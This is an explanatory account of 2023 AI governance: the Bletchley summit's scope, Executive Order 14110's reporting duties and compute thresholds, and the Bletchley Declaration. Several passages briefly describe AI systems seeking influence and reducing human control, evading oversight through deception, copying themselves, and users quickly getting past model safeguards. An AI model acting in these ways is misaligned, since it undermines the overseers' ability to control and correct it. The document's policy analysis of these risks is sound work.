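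The section on societal harms covers false and unreliable information, disruption to jobs, and bias. Officials explained that developers usually cannot remove bias by deleting race and gender from the training data, since a model can infer them from names and places. They also wrote that discrimination "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the system behaves in a way its developers did not intend. If that is right, research on bias overlaps with research on controlling advanced systems, which makes it harder to justify assigning one topic to Bletchley and the other to the OECD.

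The two papers also treat false information differently. In September, ministers listed misinformation among the harms to be addressed in other forums. In October, officials counted the unintentional spread of falsehoods as a societal harm but put deliberate disinformation campaigns under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. Anderljung and colleagues had similarly listed highly persuasive, personalised disinformation as a dangerous capability. A delegate who had read both papers could reasonably have been unsure whether the summit would cover faked videos of candidates.

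Officials acknowledged that both chosen risks were uncertain. On biological weapons, they wrote that it was unclear whether frontier models added anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies had not yet controlled for this. They said people might lose control of AI by gradually handing over important decisions until they could not easily take them back, or because a system actively sought influence for itself. They reported that many experts thought the likelihood of this very low, while many others thought a permanent and catastrophic loss of control was a real possibility.

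By contrast, the paper describes harm from biased and inaccurate systems as already happening, and mentions medical algorithms that had misdiagnosed patients in the United States. A government can still reasonably give priority to a less certain danger if the damage would be far greater. DSIT made this argument when critics objected to the summit's scope, and it was a better defence than the claim that other forums were dealing with the other risks.

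### Objections and replies

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected before the scope paper came out. In *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, published on 7 September, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) wrote that a frontier is "necessarily a moving horizon" and so "a poor target for regulation". In July, their colleague Andrew Strait had called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" and complained that it left out existing models. Davies and Birtwistle wanted safety to cover everything from accidents and misuse to poor working conditions in the AI supply chain and the concentration of economic power. They pointed out that people already use "safety" broadly for food, medicines and air travel.

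They also drew on the institute's research, which suggested that risk depends heavily on where people use a system, so a model far behind the frontier can do unexpected harm in a new setting. They argued that measures such as testing before release would help with several kinds of harm at once, so governments did not have to choose which to address.

DSIT replied through Tech Monitor, a trade publication, that frontier models would remain the focus because of the severity of the risks and the speed of development. It would look at other risks with academics, charities and civil society groups, partly through fringe events. As for the frontier shifting over time, the government had said in the scope paper that it was working to identify where the frontier was and where it might go next. The words "match or exceed" also addressed Strait's complaint about existing models, but they were easy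 to miss. Tech Monitor described frontier models as those larger or more powerful than any currently available.

A definition that changes over time is a serious problem for a law, because companies need to know in advance whether they must comply. It matters much less for a conference or a testing team, and can even help by directing researchers to the newest models. Britain was not proposing a law in 2023, so the objection was more of a warning about laws that might follow. DSIT's reply did not address the point about weaker models in new settings.

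Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London, proposed adding electoral misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights, privacy and the rights of creators to the agenda. Allan Nixon, a former special adviser to the prime minister, also thought the scope was too narrow. Academics writing for the Edinburgh Futures Institute argued that no safety-critical field had ever learned more about its risks by drawing on a narrower range of expertise.

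The largest protest was an open letter to Sunak on 30 October, in which more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called the summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, and announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO.

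Critics complained that the summit concentrated on remote "existential risks" when people were already being fired by algorithm, unfairly profiled for loans and subjected to discredited predictive policing. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". Critics also objected that the companies that built frontier systems would be at Bletchley helping to shape the rules, while the workers and communities most affected by AI had been "marginalised". Kate Bell of the TUC said it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who decided.

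On the first complaint, the government still held, as in the scope paper, that other forums and domestic policy covered those harms. On the second, it had argued that a useful discussion had to be small, and it had invited some of its critics. It listed the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute among the attendees, and AI Now had also signed the letter. Burke therefore overstated things when she said the government had "excluded" critical expert voices. The letter more accurately called civil society's involvement "selective and limited".

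Ministers arranged four official events in October for people without an invitation, with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade association techUK and the Royal Society. Donelan and Clifford also answered questions from the public online. The government promised that the workshops would "feed directly into the summit planning". But it had fixed the scope before the first workshop, and the Royal Society's event was only a week before the summit. Participants could perhaps influence what delegates said about the two risks, but they had little chance of adding a third. The letter's three coordinators were due to speak at a separate AI and Society Forum at the Wellcome Collection in London on 31 October.

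The disagreement continued at the summit. In AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, civil society participants urged governments to prioritise well-established harms, such as algorithms that affect workers' pay or decide who receives benefits. Vice President Harris made a similar case in London on 1 November, and the declaration countries agreed that day also mentioned bias and privacy.

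### How the definition has fared

The government evidently meant "today's" in the UK definition to refer to the time of reading rather than to September 2023, since it wrote about where the frontier "may advance to in the future". On that reading, GPT-4 stopped counting as frontier AI long ago. If "today's" meant September 2023, every model that matches GPT-4 would always count, including many cheap ones in 2026.

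That reading has worked well for deciding what to test. In October 2023 officials said that AI agents, which carry out long sequences of actions towards a goal, tended to get stuck in loops and fail at crucial steps. Agents have since become far more capable, and the definition still covers them without amendment.

A model does not become less dangerous when a better one overtakes it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terms in the field, warned that a relative definition would leave a regulatory gap around harmful capabilities that were no longer at the frontier, and would force regulators to keep updating their rules. The review gives a precedent from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of "high-performance" computers and had to raise its threshold six times within a decade.

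The summit's diagram had this problem from the start, because it excluded foundation models below the frontier but included dangerous narrow models. That made little difference in 2023, when officials thought even the best general models had only limited effects on biological and chemical risks. By 2026, a model that anyone can download may be well behind the frontier and still be more capable than any model available at the time of the summit. The 2023 discussion paper had already noted that people could cheaply retrain such models to remove their safety features.

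Companies have meanwhile moved towards fixed limits. The OECD reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had published safety frameworks with thresholds at which the risks from their systems would be unacceptable. These thresholds are closer to the danger-based test that Anderljung and colleagues proposed than to the UK government's comparison with rival models. They also raise the difficulty those researchers identified, because someone has to be able to tell when a model has crossed one.

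## Executive Order 14110: the duties given to the Commerce Department and NIST

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before Britain's Bletchley summit began. An executive order is a written direction from the president to the federal government. It cannot make new law or provide money that Congress has not approved, but agencies must carry it out as far as existing laws and budgets allow. Biden gave most federal departments tasks related to AI, usually with a deadline. Much of the US institute's early work came from the tasks he gave to the Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST.

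### Eight principles

The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In section 2, Biden set out eight principles for agencies to follow:

1. AI must be safe and secure.
2. The government should promote responsible innovation, competition and collaboration.
3. AI development should support American workers.
4. AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.
5. The government must protect people who use or buy AI products.
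6. It must also protect privacy and civil liberties.
7. It should manage the risks of its own use of AI.
8. The United States should lead other countries in making AI safe and useful.

Security and civil rights have equal standing in this list. Under safety, Biden named biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the most pressing security risks. Under civil rights, he promised not to tolerate the use of AI against people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice". The order covered both subjects, whereas British ministers had kept discrimination off the Bletchley agenda. Biden assigned responsibility for the principles in later sections, where he gave dangerous capabilities and discrimination mostly to different departments.

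### What NIST had to produce

Section 4.1(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to produce the following through NIST:

- a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, video or sound
- a companion to its guidance on secure software development, covering generative AI and dual-use foundation models
- guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
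- guidelines to help developers red-team their own models
- testbeds (facilities for running such tests), with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation

Under these duties, NIST would write the testing methods and developers would run the tests. NIST was not required to test any company's model itself. This arrangement suited an agency with no regulatory powers, but Ian Hogarth's taskforce in London was preparing to do hands-on testing of its own.

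Section 4.1(b) gave the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, a more hands-on job. The department had to build tools for checking whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to infrastructure and energy security. The tools had to work for current models and for those officials could expect in the near future.

Biden's examples of harmful capabilities are all about security, but a generative AI companion faithful to NIST's broad framework would also have to cover discrimination. This gave NIST a basis for working on bias in large models, although Biden had not listed bias among the agency's priorities.

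### Compulsory reports from developers

Section 4.2(a) contains the strongest duty on AI companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require ongoing reports to the government from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or intended to. The companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers. They also had to disclose who held each model's weights, how the company guarded those weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests.

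Those tests would eventually follow NIST's guidelines. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers:

- helping non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- copying itself and spreading

This interim list omits bias, even though the order's definition of red-teaming includes searching for discriminatory outputs. NIST could in principle have put bias tests in its guidelines, and companies would then have had to report the results.

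*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using computing power to decide which models to regulate, points out that the order did not require red-teaming or security measures. A company that had run no tests therefore had no results to report. The paper argues that the duty to report would still push companies towards red-teaming and security measures, because they would not want to look irresponsible.

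The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that mainly handles export controls, wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products. It argued that the government therefore needed to know which models companies were developing, how reliable they were, and whether an enemy could sabotage them. BIS said the government also had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

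The order's reporting requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, which probably limited what the government could ask companies. The act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security, energy production and space, but it would still be hard to justify using it to make a company report that its chatbot gives poorer teenagers worse career advice.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a different Commerce Department office from NIST, was responsible for compelling companies to report. BIS sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. In September it proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report every quarter on their recent activities and their plans for the next six months. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns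 that information of this kind could become a prime target for espionage.

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. President Trump revoked the order two months later. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reported that in June 2026 he signed another order that made government review of new frontier models before release voluntary.

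### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

"Dual-use" is an older term for technology with both civilian and military uses. Under the definition in section 3(k), as printed in the Federal Register, a dual-use foundation model has several features. Its developer trains it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters, and people can apply it in a wide range of contexts. Finally, it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Biden gave three examples:

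- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

A model meets the order's definition even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous capabilities. This was a sensible precaution, since the UK institute's early tests showed that people could quickly get past such safeguards.

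Weapons and cyberattacks are forms of misuse, and a model that evades oversight is a case of loss of control. The White House had therefore chosen the same two risks as British ministers did for Bletchley. But the American definition depends on how dangerous a model is, not on how it compares with other models, so it still covers a model after better ones appear.

Like the danger-based definition that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed in July, the order's definition can be applied only after someone has judged whether a model is dangerous. A company that is still planning a training run cannot be sure what the model will be able to do.

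### The interim thresholds

Biden's answer was to add numbers that a company could check in advance. He told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until then, under section 4.2(b), companies had to report on:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
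- any model trained with more than 10^23 operations, if the data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA or proteins
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second

An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. The limits for models are in total operations, and the limit for clusters is in operations per second. A cluster at the limit, running at full speed, would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the general threshold. No company gets the full theoretical speed out of its chips, and at 40% of that speed the run would take about 29 days. At full speed, the same cluster would reach the threshold for a biological model in about 17 minutes.

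Section 4.2(c) applied the same two general figures to foreign customers of American cloud companies. Commerce had to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Until Commerce set its own criteria, a model counted if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster of the size described above.

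### How many models have crossed 10^26

OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates 2.1 × 10^25 operations, based on the hardware and the length of the training run, which is about a fifth of the order's threshold for models. A computing cluster at the order's threshold for clusters could in theory perform that many operations in less than two and a half days.

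GPT-4, the most famous model of 2023, was well below the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes the American thresholds as designed for future models, and notes that no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 by July 2024. The European Union set its threshold for models with "systemic risk" ten times lower, at 10^25, which is low enough to include GPT-4. A high threshold affects few companies and focuses on the models whose abilities are hardest to predict. It makes sense if officials believe that no existing model is dangerous, even with later improvements. If they are wrong, they get no reports on dangerous models below the threshold.

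The first model to exceed the order's compute threshold was apparently Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies it as the earliest such model in Epoch's database. Trump had already revoked the order by then, but the reporting duty had covered planned and ongoing training as well as finished models, so it could have applied to Grok 3 while xAI was still training it.

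In a list from mid-2025, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations and training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26, though it marks the second figure as speculative. In an undated summary of its research, Epoch AI names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Grok 3 and Grok 4 therefore almost certainly passed the threshold in 2025, and Claude Opus 4 probably did.

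Many developers do not publish enough information for a firm count, so figures for late 2026 are projections. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 in its central scenario, about 10 in its slow scenario and about 80 in its fast one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many such runs the largest data centre could complete in a month. At that rate, it would reach the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in about a week.

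A fixed threshold meant for a few exceptional models will therefore cover more models every year unless officials raise it. Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year, according to their median forecasts. The relative threshold is closer to the UK's definition of the frontier and has the same weakness.

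Computation has also become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. This is a good reason to treat the threshold as a way of deciding which models to look at first, as Biden did, rather than as a measure of danger.

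### The lower threshold for biology

The threshold for biological models was 1,000 times lower. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that one model had already passed it. That model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold, and developers were using eight to ten times more computation for such models each year. Tech Policy Press has since noted that some biological models meet or exceed the threshold.

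Many of these models would not fit the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, since they work only on biology and some are fairly small. The lower threshold still covered them, much as British ministers at Bletchley made an exception for dangerous narrow systems.

Epoch AI pointed out a gap in the biological threshold, which applied only to models trained using "primarily" biological data. A general model trained with 10^25 operations could train on all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences, and they would still be a small part of its data. It would be below the general threshold and exempt from the biological one, even if it was better at biology than the specialised models that companies had to report.

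*Training Compute Thresholds* leaves open whether a computing threshold makes sense for biology at all. Data quality matters more for specialised biological tools than for general models, and the tools need about a hundredth of the computation. A threshold low enough to include them could apply to very many laboratories.

### Which department got which harm

Biden divided the main harms among departments as follows:

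| Harm or task | Main departments and offices | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and red-teaming guidelines for dangerous capabilities | Commerce, through NIST | 4.1(a) |
| Tools to test for nuclear, chemical and biological threats | Energy | 4.1(b) |
| Reports from developers of the largest models | Commerce | 4.2 |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure, and its failure | Homeland Security, with the agencies for each sector | 4.3 |
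| Use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction | Homeland Security | 4.4 |
| Fake images, video and audio | Commerce | 4.5 |
| Job losses and surveillance at work | Labor | 6 |
| Discrimination in policing and the courts | Attorney General | 7.1 |
| Wrongful denial of public benefits | Health and Human Services; Agriculture | 7.2 |
| Discrimination in hiring and housing | Labor; Housing and Urban Development | 7.3 |
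| Harm to patients, passengers and students | Health and Human Services; Transportation; Education | 8 |
| Loss of privacy | Office of Management and Budget | 9 |

Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security got most of the work on dangerous capabilities, and other departments got most of the work on discrimination, consumers and workers. NIST was a partial exception. Section 9(b) required it to write guidelines for evaluating techniques that protect individuals' privacy when agencies share data about groups. Section 10.1(d) required it to help agencies meet minimum standards for their own use of AI, which would include checks for algorithmic discrimination and human review of adverse decisions. For biosecurity, section 4.4 gave NIST the task of helping to develop screening methods for companies that sell synthetic DNA. A related condition, that researchers with federal funding buy DNA only from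 suppliers who screen their orders, continued after Biden's order ended, and the Center for Health Security notes that a later order renewed it.

Biden's order divided the work more convincingly than British ministers had for Bletchley, when they pointed to other forums without saying who would do what. Biden usually named an official, a task and a date. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, for instance, had 180 days to publish a plan for the algorithms that states use to run benefit programmes, covering checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human reviewer. Critics of the Bletchley agenda had complained about this kind of harm.

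The tasks varied in strength, however. Much of the work on discrimination consisted of guidance, reports and meetings. Biden's definition of "agency" excludes the independent regulators, so he could only encourage the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to act on biased lending. But developers of the largest models had to report to the government.

Existing law reasonably explains some of this difference. Discrimination in hiring, housing and lending was already illegal, and Biden told the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of the laws against it. Officials had much less law to apply if a company was about to release a model that could help someone make a weapon, so they needed information first.

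But the arrangement did not give anyone the useful job of testing the most advanced models for bias before release. Section 7.3 required the Department of Labor to advise federal contractors on how to avoid discrimination when they use AI to hire. That guidance might help an employer with a biased product, but it would not reveal the flaw in the underlying model before other companies built products on it. The closest provision was section 10.1, which required the Office of Management and Budget to recommend tests for discriminatory outputs from generative AI, but only for systems that federal agencies used.

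### The order does not mention an AI Safety Institute

Executive Order 14110 does not contain the words "AI Safety Institute". The word "institute" appears in the names of NIST and the National Institutes of Health. Biden also asked for at least four new National AI Research Institutes and for institutes that would help small businesses use AI.

Biden did create or request some bodies with names similar to that of a safety institute, but none of them would test advanced models. The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, in section 4.3, would advise the Secretary of Homeland Security and the operators of critical infrastructure. The AI safety program in section 8 would track clinical errors that AI causes in healthcare. The White House AI Council, in section 12, would coordinate the agencies. Biden came closest to describing a safety institute under his first principle, where he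 wrote that safe AI requires "policies, institutions, and, as appropriate, other mechanisms" to test systems before use.

The order gave NIST duties that the US institute could take over, but it did not create the institute or define its remit. When the government announced the institute two days later, the Commerce Department still had to decide which of those duties the institute would take on and whether it would also test models itself.

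## The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order, 28 countries and the European Union published a joint declaration on AI at Bletchley Park. They called bias, privacy and human rights critically important issues, but agreed to work together mainly on frontier AI.

### Two subjects in one text

The official version is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the first paragraph, the governments affirm that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". In the second, they list areas where people already encounter AI, including housing, employment, education, health and justice, and say they want everyone to benefit from it.

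The third paragraph covers risks in those same areas of daily life. The governments say that human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias and privacy need attention, and they add the danger of manipulated or deceptive content. They call all of these "critically important" and say that dealing with them is urgent. Five weeks earlier, British ministers had left bias and misinformation off the summit's agenda.

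In the fourth paragraph, the governments address "particular safety risks" at the frontier. They use the British definition of frontier AI almost word for word, including its exception for harmful narrow systems. They name the same two risks, misuse and problems of control, and say they are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also say that frontier systems may amplify the risk of disinformation, which appears in both halves of the text. They see a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and conclude that understanding these risks is "especially urgent".

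That wording gives frontier risks a slight priority over everyday harms, which the declaration describes only as urgent. It also calls for a different response, because the governments wanted to address the everyday harms but first to understand the frontier risks, which is a job for researchers and testers.

The next three paragraphs deal with cooperation, developing countries and companies. The governments wanted to help poorer countries build their own AI capacity. They gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for keeping those systems safe, including by testing them, and encouraged the developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities.

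### What the governments agreed to do

On bias, privacy and the other everyday harms, the governments "welcome" work in other forums. On frontier AI, they "resolve to intensify and sustain" their own cooperation and to bring in more countries. They then set out an "agenda for addressing frontier AI risk" with two parts:

- to identify the safety risks that concern all of them, and build shared scientific evidence about those risks as AI becomes more capable
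- to develop policies in each country to keep people safe from those risks, including more openness from frontier developers, ways to measure and test safety, and expertise in government

The signatories also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They named future AI Safety Summits as a place to work on frontier risks and looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

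The governments' only commitment on the wider subject was to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI" through existing forums and other initiatives. They set no agenda and created no research network for this work. Critics of the British scope could quote the declaration's third paragraph against ministers, but could not point to any new joint work on discrimination.

### The qualifiers

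The word "appropriate" occurs nine times in the declaration. In the most important case, the governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. They would all try to understand the risks, but each could decide whether to act on them.

They also recognised twice that countries might take different approaches "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This let the European Union continue with a law that sorts AI systems into risk categories, while Britain relied on its existing regulators. The governments also said that countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach, a term from the title of Britain's March white paper.

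The declaration creates no organisation, puts no legal duty on any government or company, and has no means of enforcement. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticised the text for being "apparently non-binding" and for lacking steps towards regulation. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, thought this criticism set the wrong standard. He wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Bletchley was more of a conference than a summit and was never going to produce a legally binding agreement. He thought the alternative was no discussion at all.

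### The phrase about public-sector capability

The Bletchley Declaration did not mention AI safety institutes. The closest reference was in the second part of its agenda, which listed "developing relevant public sector capability and scientific research" alongside tools for safety testing. This described what the British taskforce was doing, and a new institute could cite it as evidence of international support, but the declaration did not commit any government to setting up an institute.

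British officials were using the phrase by 2 November, when the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) said that the new UK institute would "build public sector capability" to test and research AI safety.

The words were already in a draft dated 16 October, ten days before Sunak announced his institute. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quote them from a copy seen by Bloomberg. Britain was therefore asking other countries to endorse this kind of work before it told the public about the institute.

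The phrase supports a narrow remit better than a broad one because it is part of the agenda on frontier risk. An institute that wanted to test for bias could cite the third paragraph, but the governments had not linked that paragraph to testing or to new government capability.

### How the draft changed

The passages that Milligan and Deutsch quote from the October draft differ from the final text in several places:

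| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks may arise" |
| What loss of control means | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
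| The most powerful systems | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| Measures for evaluating AI | "clear" | "appropriate" |

Negotiators kept the word "catastrophic" but made most of the language around it milder. The biggest change was to the wording on loss of control. The draft described AI systems that might pursue influence for themselves, which many experts thought very unlikely. The final wording also covers a system that misunderstands what people want, so a sceptical government could accept it more easily.

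Officials had aimed to settle the wording by 25 October. The Washington Post's *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks* (2023) noted that governments released the declaration at the start of the summit. It took this as a sign that they had already agreed on as much as they could. The discussions at Bletchley therefore had no effect on the text.

### Who agreed to it

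The 28 countries included the United States, India and Brazil, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. CSIS counted nine of the original 28 that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Their participation strengthened Britain's case for a new meeting on frontier AI. It also weakened the case for leaving other harms to existing forums, because the nine did not belong to three of the four forums that British ministers had named.

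China's presence was controversial. Michael Kratsios, who had been US chief technology officer under President Trump, told The Washington Post that he was "extremely disappointed" and that it was a mistake to expect China to do what it said. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, said in the ChinaTalk interview *Matt Clifford* that an international conversation about governing AI would not have been credible without inviting China.

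Clifford had gone to Beijing for talks and found people there more willing to discuss AI safety than he had expected. Their list of risks was very similar to the one he knew from Western debates. The Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, gave a presentation that covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves.

He said that Britain had always expected the global part of the agreement to be "thin", with a thicker layer of cooperation among Western countries. That layer included a separate agreement on 2 November between a smaller group of governments and the leading companies to test new models. Frontier risk was probably also easier to work on with China than surveillance or civil rights would have been. If so, diplomacy gave Britain another reason to keep the agenda narrow.

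### Who wanted the broader language?

Neither Clifford nor the Bloomberg reporters name the government that asked for the paragraph on fairness, bias and privacy. The United States is the most plausible candidate. On the eve of the summit, ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), a republished Washington Post report, described "diverging priorities" in London and Washington, where Sunak talked about loss of control and the White House talked about bias and jobs as well as national security. According to a person familiar with the matter, Vice President Harris's office had helped get civil society leaders invited. On the day the declaration came out, Harris argued in London for a broader idea of AI safety.

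This is circumstantial evidence, and other governments had similar interests. India's technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, told the summit that his country viewed AI in terms of openness, safety, trust and accountability, ThePrint reported. The European Commission wanted the text to fit its own AI law. But Milligan and Deutsch report that the Commission's concerns included cyberattacks and loss of control, so Europe was not concerned only with present harms.

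### Four discussions of risk

On 1 November, delegates divided into eight closed roundtables, four on risks and four on what to do about them. Two of the risk sessions, on misuse and on loss of control, matched the British scope. The other two covered unpredictable advances and the effects of frontier AI on society. Britain had kept the discussion limited to frontier models but loosened its limits on which harms people could discuss. The UK government published the chairs' conclusions that day in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

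The misuse group, under the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, concluded that models like GPT-4 made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. The summary does not give the group's evidence. In their discussion paper a week earlier, British officials had been less sure about biological weapons.

Josephine Teo, a minister from Singapore, chaired the session on loss of control. Her group thought that current systems were fairly easy to control and posed no existential risk. It was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially escaped human control, and there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems. The group suggested that governments might need to restrict or even pause some frontier development.

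The session on society took a much more alarming view of existing AI, concluding that the risks from known frontier systems were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The group wanted tests of AI models to include effects on society and take account of how people used the models in practice. It also wanted governments to put a wide range of citizens on their advisory boards. A testing institute that followed this advice would need a much broader remit than one that followed Champagne's group.

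Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired that session. She had told The Washington Post before the summit that AI was "already causing problems in the present", so her summary may reflect her own views as well as her group's. None of the eight summaries attributes an opinion to a named delegate or country, so they are good evidence that people disagreed but not of how many were on each side.

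The policy roundtables show that little about the institutes was settled. Donelan's group wanted trusted outside bodies, such as the new British and American institutes, to provide standard tests for companies' models. Another group, led by Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, wanted to address misuse, loss of control and wider societal harms, and thought "further consideration is needed to understand what work such institutes will take on".

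### The chair's summary

The UK government published its overall account the next day. Participants had recognised misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", and had expressed "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". Many wanted to tackle current harms alongside frontier risks, with "the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency". Their examples included election falsehoods, crime, inequality and discrimination.

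In the declaration, governments described only frontier risks as "especially urgent". Britain's summary of the meeting shows that many participants did not accept that priority. This part of the summary is more credible because Britain had organised the meeting around frontier risk and had strong reason to report agreement on it.

Two people from different sides of the debate also heard support for addressing both frontier risks and present harms. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told The Washington Post that ministers accepted the importance of frontier risks but insisted on tackling harms to people's lives now. Officials on one of her panels had discussed automated systems in criminal justice. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the March call for a pause, reported a "surprising consensus" that people could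 address both kinds of threat.

Martin heard a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" at Bletchley between people who thought AI might destroy humanity and others, including Meta's representatives, who took a fairly benign view of its dangers. He put himself in a middle group that saw many separate and manageable problems, from biased public services to biological weapons. He thought even the optimists would accept some monitoring of existential risk, and that the dispute was therefore over how to divide "finite effort".

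Drawing on his own field, cybersecurity, Martin warned that governments had once concentrated on a catastrophic "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and had paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that criminals and spies exploited every day. Before the summit, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had argued for early work on the largest risks, saying that nobody should wait until the eve of artificial general intelligence to discuss its dangers. Martin's example shows that preparing for a dramatic threat can divert attention from ordinary ones, but it is not evidence of whether the dangers Hassabis described are real.

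His point about effort also shows the weakness of the consensus that Tegmark described. Ministers at a conference can treat two problems as equally urgent without committing any resources, but the head of a small institute who does so has to divide its limited effort between them.

Participants left several more ambitious ideas for later summits. Some suggested that governments should treat certain models as dangerous until proven safe, or should test models early in training. Several people thought voluntary commitments would eventually have to become law. Others raised the risk of election interference and the need to protect the widest range of people from AI's harms.

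### Yoshua Bengio's report

The governments did start one project on shared evidence. On 2 November, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who already sat on the taskforce's advisory board, to lead a review of research on frontier AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier* (2023) sets out the terms. Bengio and other academics would summarise the best existing studies and identify research priorities. An expert panel of representatives from different countries would advise them, and Britain would provide the staff.

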